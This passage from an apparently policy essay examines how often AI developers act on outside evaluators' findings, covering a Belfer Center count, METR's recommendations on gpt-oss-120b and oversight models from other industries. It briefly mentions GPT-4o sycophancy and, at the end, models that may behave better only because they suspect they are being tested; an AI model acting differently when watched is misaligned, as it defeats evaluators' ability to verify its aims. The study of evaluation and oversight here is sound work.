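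The FRONTIER Act is better designed on this point. It lets the government act at once but makes orders expire, requires written reasons and gives the developer a hearing. It would still work poorly for a typical challenge to an alignment claim, in which an evaluator finds the developer's evidence too weak but cannot show that the model is dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prove to a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the reviewer could at least reject the evidence and require the developer to respond in writing, but the developer could keep selling the model in the meantime.

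## How often companies acted on outside findings

In most places, an AI developer can legally ignore an outside evaluator's findings. Well-known cases, such as Apollo's advice on an early version of Claude Opus 4, are a poor guide to how often this happens, because cases become well known partly by being unusual. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to count company responses across the whole field in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. Of 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, they found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record for 154, or 86%.

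### From 1,120 findings to 25

Casper and colleagues examined 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings, then narrowed these to the ones a company might be expected to act on.

A finding stayed on the list only if it was adverse, rested on empirical evidence and concerned an identifiable model or developer. It also had to describe what could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks. Most of these findings met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

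| Stage | Findings left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse and potentially hazardous | 211 | 18.8% |
| Met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 84.8% |
| Had a specific, proportionate and public company response | 25 | 14.0% |

The fair response rate is 25 out of 179, or about 14%. The rate across all 1,120 findings is 2.2%, but many of those findings probably gave the developer nothing to fix.

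Defining hazards by the developers' own frameworks was a shrewd choice because a company can't easily call a finding trivial if it concerns a danger the industry has promised to manage. But the count may miss faults the frameworks don't cover. For example, OpenAI's checks for severe risk did not cover the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update, so an outsider's report of a similar fault might not have been counted.

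A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly documented it with explicit attribution. Anthropic's 2025 statement that an attack by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards would count. Its corrections to its risk reports after METR's reviews would not, because rewording a claim is not a mitigation. The 25 responses therefore correspond to the third and fourth levels of the outcome scale. The other 154 findings could include some that led a company to reword a claim or to fix a fault without crediting anyone.

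The researchers also looked for responses from policymakers. They documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 potentially hazardous findings (19%), but binding action in only one case. This rate can't be compared directly with the rate for companies, because the two have different denominators and taking up a finding without binding anyone is easier than changing a product.

The 14% figure covers every kind of hazard in the frameworks, so it is not a response rate for alignment findings alone. The rate for alignment could well be lower, judging by the fact that the UK AI Security Institute has had more success with misuse filters than with alignment.

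### Could the companies have fixed more than they said?

A company may have decent reasons to fix a fault quietly. Describing the fix could help attackers, and crediting an outsider means admitting that the company's own tests missed something. Retraining also changes many things at once, often in response to several complaints, so the company may not know which report led to the fix. For instance, Anthropic's own staff had seen much of what Apollo reported about an early version of Opus 4.

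Some findings may never have reached anyone who could fix the problem. An academic who publishes a paper without contacting the developer has made only a weak challenge. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Percy Liang, Arvind Narayanan and many others, says the AI field has no culture of reporting flaws, few formal channels for doing so and no legal protection for outside evaluators. It recommends adopting conventions from software security, where researchers submit reports of flaws and companies run programmes to receive them.

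Other findings may not have justified a change. No developer seems to have replied publicly to the Belfer study, but six months earlier OpenAI had described a flaw in many evaluations in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). They treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user with a question would. Such tests may poorly predict how a model behaves as an agent with tools. OpenAI is an interested party, but outside evaluators do make mistakes, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its hacking exercise.

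If companies quietly fixed 65 of the 154 findings that had no documented response, or 42%, they would have acted on half of all 179. That seems quite possible. To have acted on 80%, they would need to have quietly fixed 119 of the 154, or 77%, which is harder to believe.

If a third of the 179 findings, or 60, deserved no change, and all 60 are among the unanswered ones, then 94 of the other 119 findings went unanswered, or 79%. If companies had also quietly fixed half of those 94, they would have ignored 47 of the 119, or 39%. These fairly generous assumptions cut the rate by more than half, but they still leave dozens of significant findings on which companies did nothing.

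Late findings also distort the results, though less, because companies had less time to act on them. A company had at most about three months to respond to a problem reported in August 2026 before the study came out. Anthropic took almost four weeks to announce its response to the UK AI Security Institute's report on Mythos 5, and retraining a model can take longer than that.

Other errors could make the companies look better than they are. A developer might credit an outsider for a repair it had already planned, or announce a safeguard that doesn't work. Findings that evaluators were not allowed to publish are also missing. Their absence could make the companies look better or worse, because a confidential finding may have led to a prompt repair before release or to nothing.

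The Belfer Center researchers found "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. This is strong evidence that outsiders usually can't tell what became of a finding, but weaker evidence that companies ignored it. Still, bank supervisors were right to judge a critic's influence by actual instances of change, and by that standard 25 instances from three and a half years of evaluations are few.

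The study's definition of a response leaves out reasoned refusals. A developer might investigate a finding, conclude that the evaluator was wrong and publish a good explanation. That would properly answer the challenge, but it would not count as a response because the company mitigated nothing. To distinguish a reasoned refusal from silence, someone has to record what the evaluator asked for and how the company answered each request.

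### OpenAI's answers to 17 recommendations

One such record exists for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to let anyone download. A company cannot recall downloaded weights, and users can train them further. OpenAI therefore tried to estimate the worst case. It trained the model for misuse and tested whether it reached the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks.

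OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to criticise the method before the release. The reviewers read a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini, and then met OpenAI's researchers. METR sent 17 recommendations to the researchers and to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and marked six as highly urgent (METR, 2025). In October 2025, METR published a summary of what happened to the recommendations.

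| Type of recommendation | Implemented, of all made | Implemented, of the highly urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's dangerous abilities | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigations | 0 of 1 | None made |
| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 8 of 17 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI put the total at nine. The difference may be that OpenAI counted the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR classed as partly addressed. OpenAI implemented only three of the 11 less urgent ones, so it seems to have agreed with METR about which recommendations mattered most.

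One urgent recommendation from METR was for further checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a wrong score on that test could affect whether OpenAI classed a model as High. OpenAI found that the test overestimated performance and reran every model on a corrected version. It also added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the data it used to train the model for misuse.

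OpenAI was less forthcoming about how it decides that a model is High. METR had asked for clear criteria and the reasons for them. OpenAI first answered that it used a "holistic process" that weighed test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Although outsiders could see that the tests had improved, they could not tell what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

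The difference between METR's 47% and the Belfer study's 14% does not show that invited reviewers are three times as influential. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, which favoured easy ones. Adding a graph is also much easier than changing a model. None of the eight recommendations that OpenAI implemented was a mitigation, so none would meet the Belfer study's definition of a response. The review also dealt with misuse, not the model's aims, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

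The log is valuable because it shows which advice OpenAI took. OpenAI's model card, its published description of the model, also has an appendix listing the recommendations the company implemented and those it did not adopt. A reader with both lists can see that the company's and the reviewer's counts differ by one, and can judge whether the rejected advice was important.

Even so, OpenAI had some control over METR's account. METR did the review under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR reported that these terms did not change its conclusions, but it did remove one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the published paper with the confidential draft and concerned OpenAI's follow-up on the criteria for High, so readers lost detail about the urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully adopted.

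### Duties to reply and to prove a repair

OpenAI had no legal duty to answer METR. In a report on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessment complements a company's own assessment teams and can help confirm safety claims and supplement expertise. On that view, an evaluator advises the company, which is free not to act on the findings.

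The Belfer Center researchers compared this with established oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies would respond more consistently if similar formal mechanisms governed access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. When it makes one to the secretary of transportation, however, the law requires the secretary to answer in writing within 90 days. The secretary must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for a refusal. The written answer shows whether the secretary considered the recommendation, even if the department rejects it.

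Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the board that oversees auditors of listed American companies keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private for a year. If the firm has not fixed the problems to the board's satisfaction by then, the board can publish its criticisms. This gives the firm a reason to fix the problems and time to do so privately. A similar rule for AI could address the concern that publishing a weakness too early helps attackers.

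Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for AI. The oversight body would receive an evaluator's full findings, including confidential ones, so that it could hold the company to any corrective action. Unresolved issues would stay visible in the assessment record. Later readers could then tell whether a fault had been fixed or forgotten, which Casper and colleagues often could not determine from public documents.

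Verifying a fix is harder for AI systems than for an audit firm's procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Casper co-wrote, reports that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. The evaluator who found a fault may therefore not get to test the repaired version before release. For a faulty filter, repeating the original attack and some variations on it would be a reasonable check.

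A repair to a model's aims is harder to confirm, even when the evaluator can repeat the test. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the successors to Mythos 5, it could not tell whether they had better aims or just suspected they were being tested.
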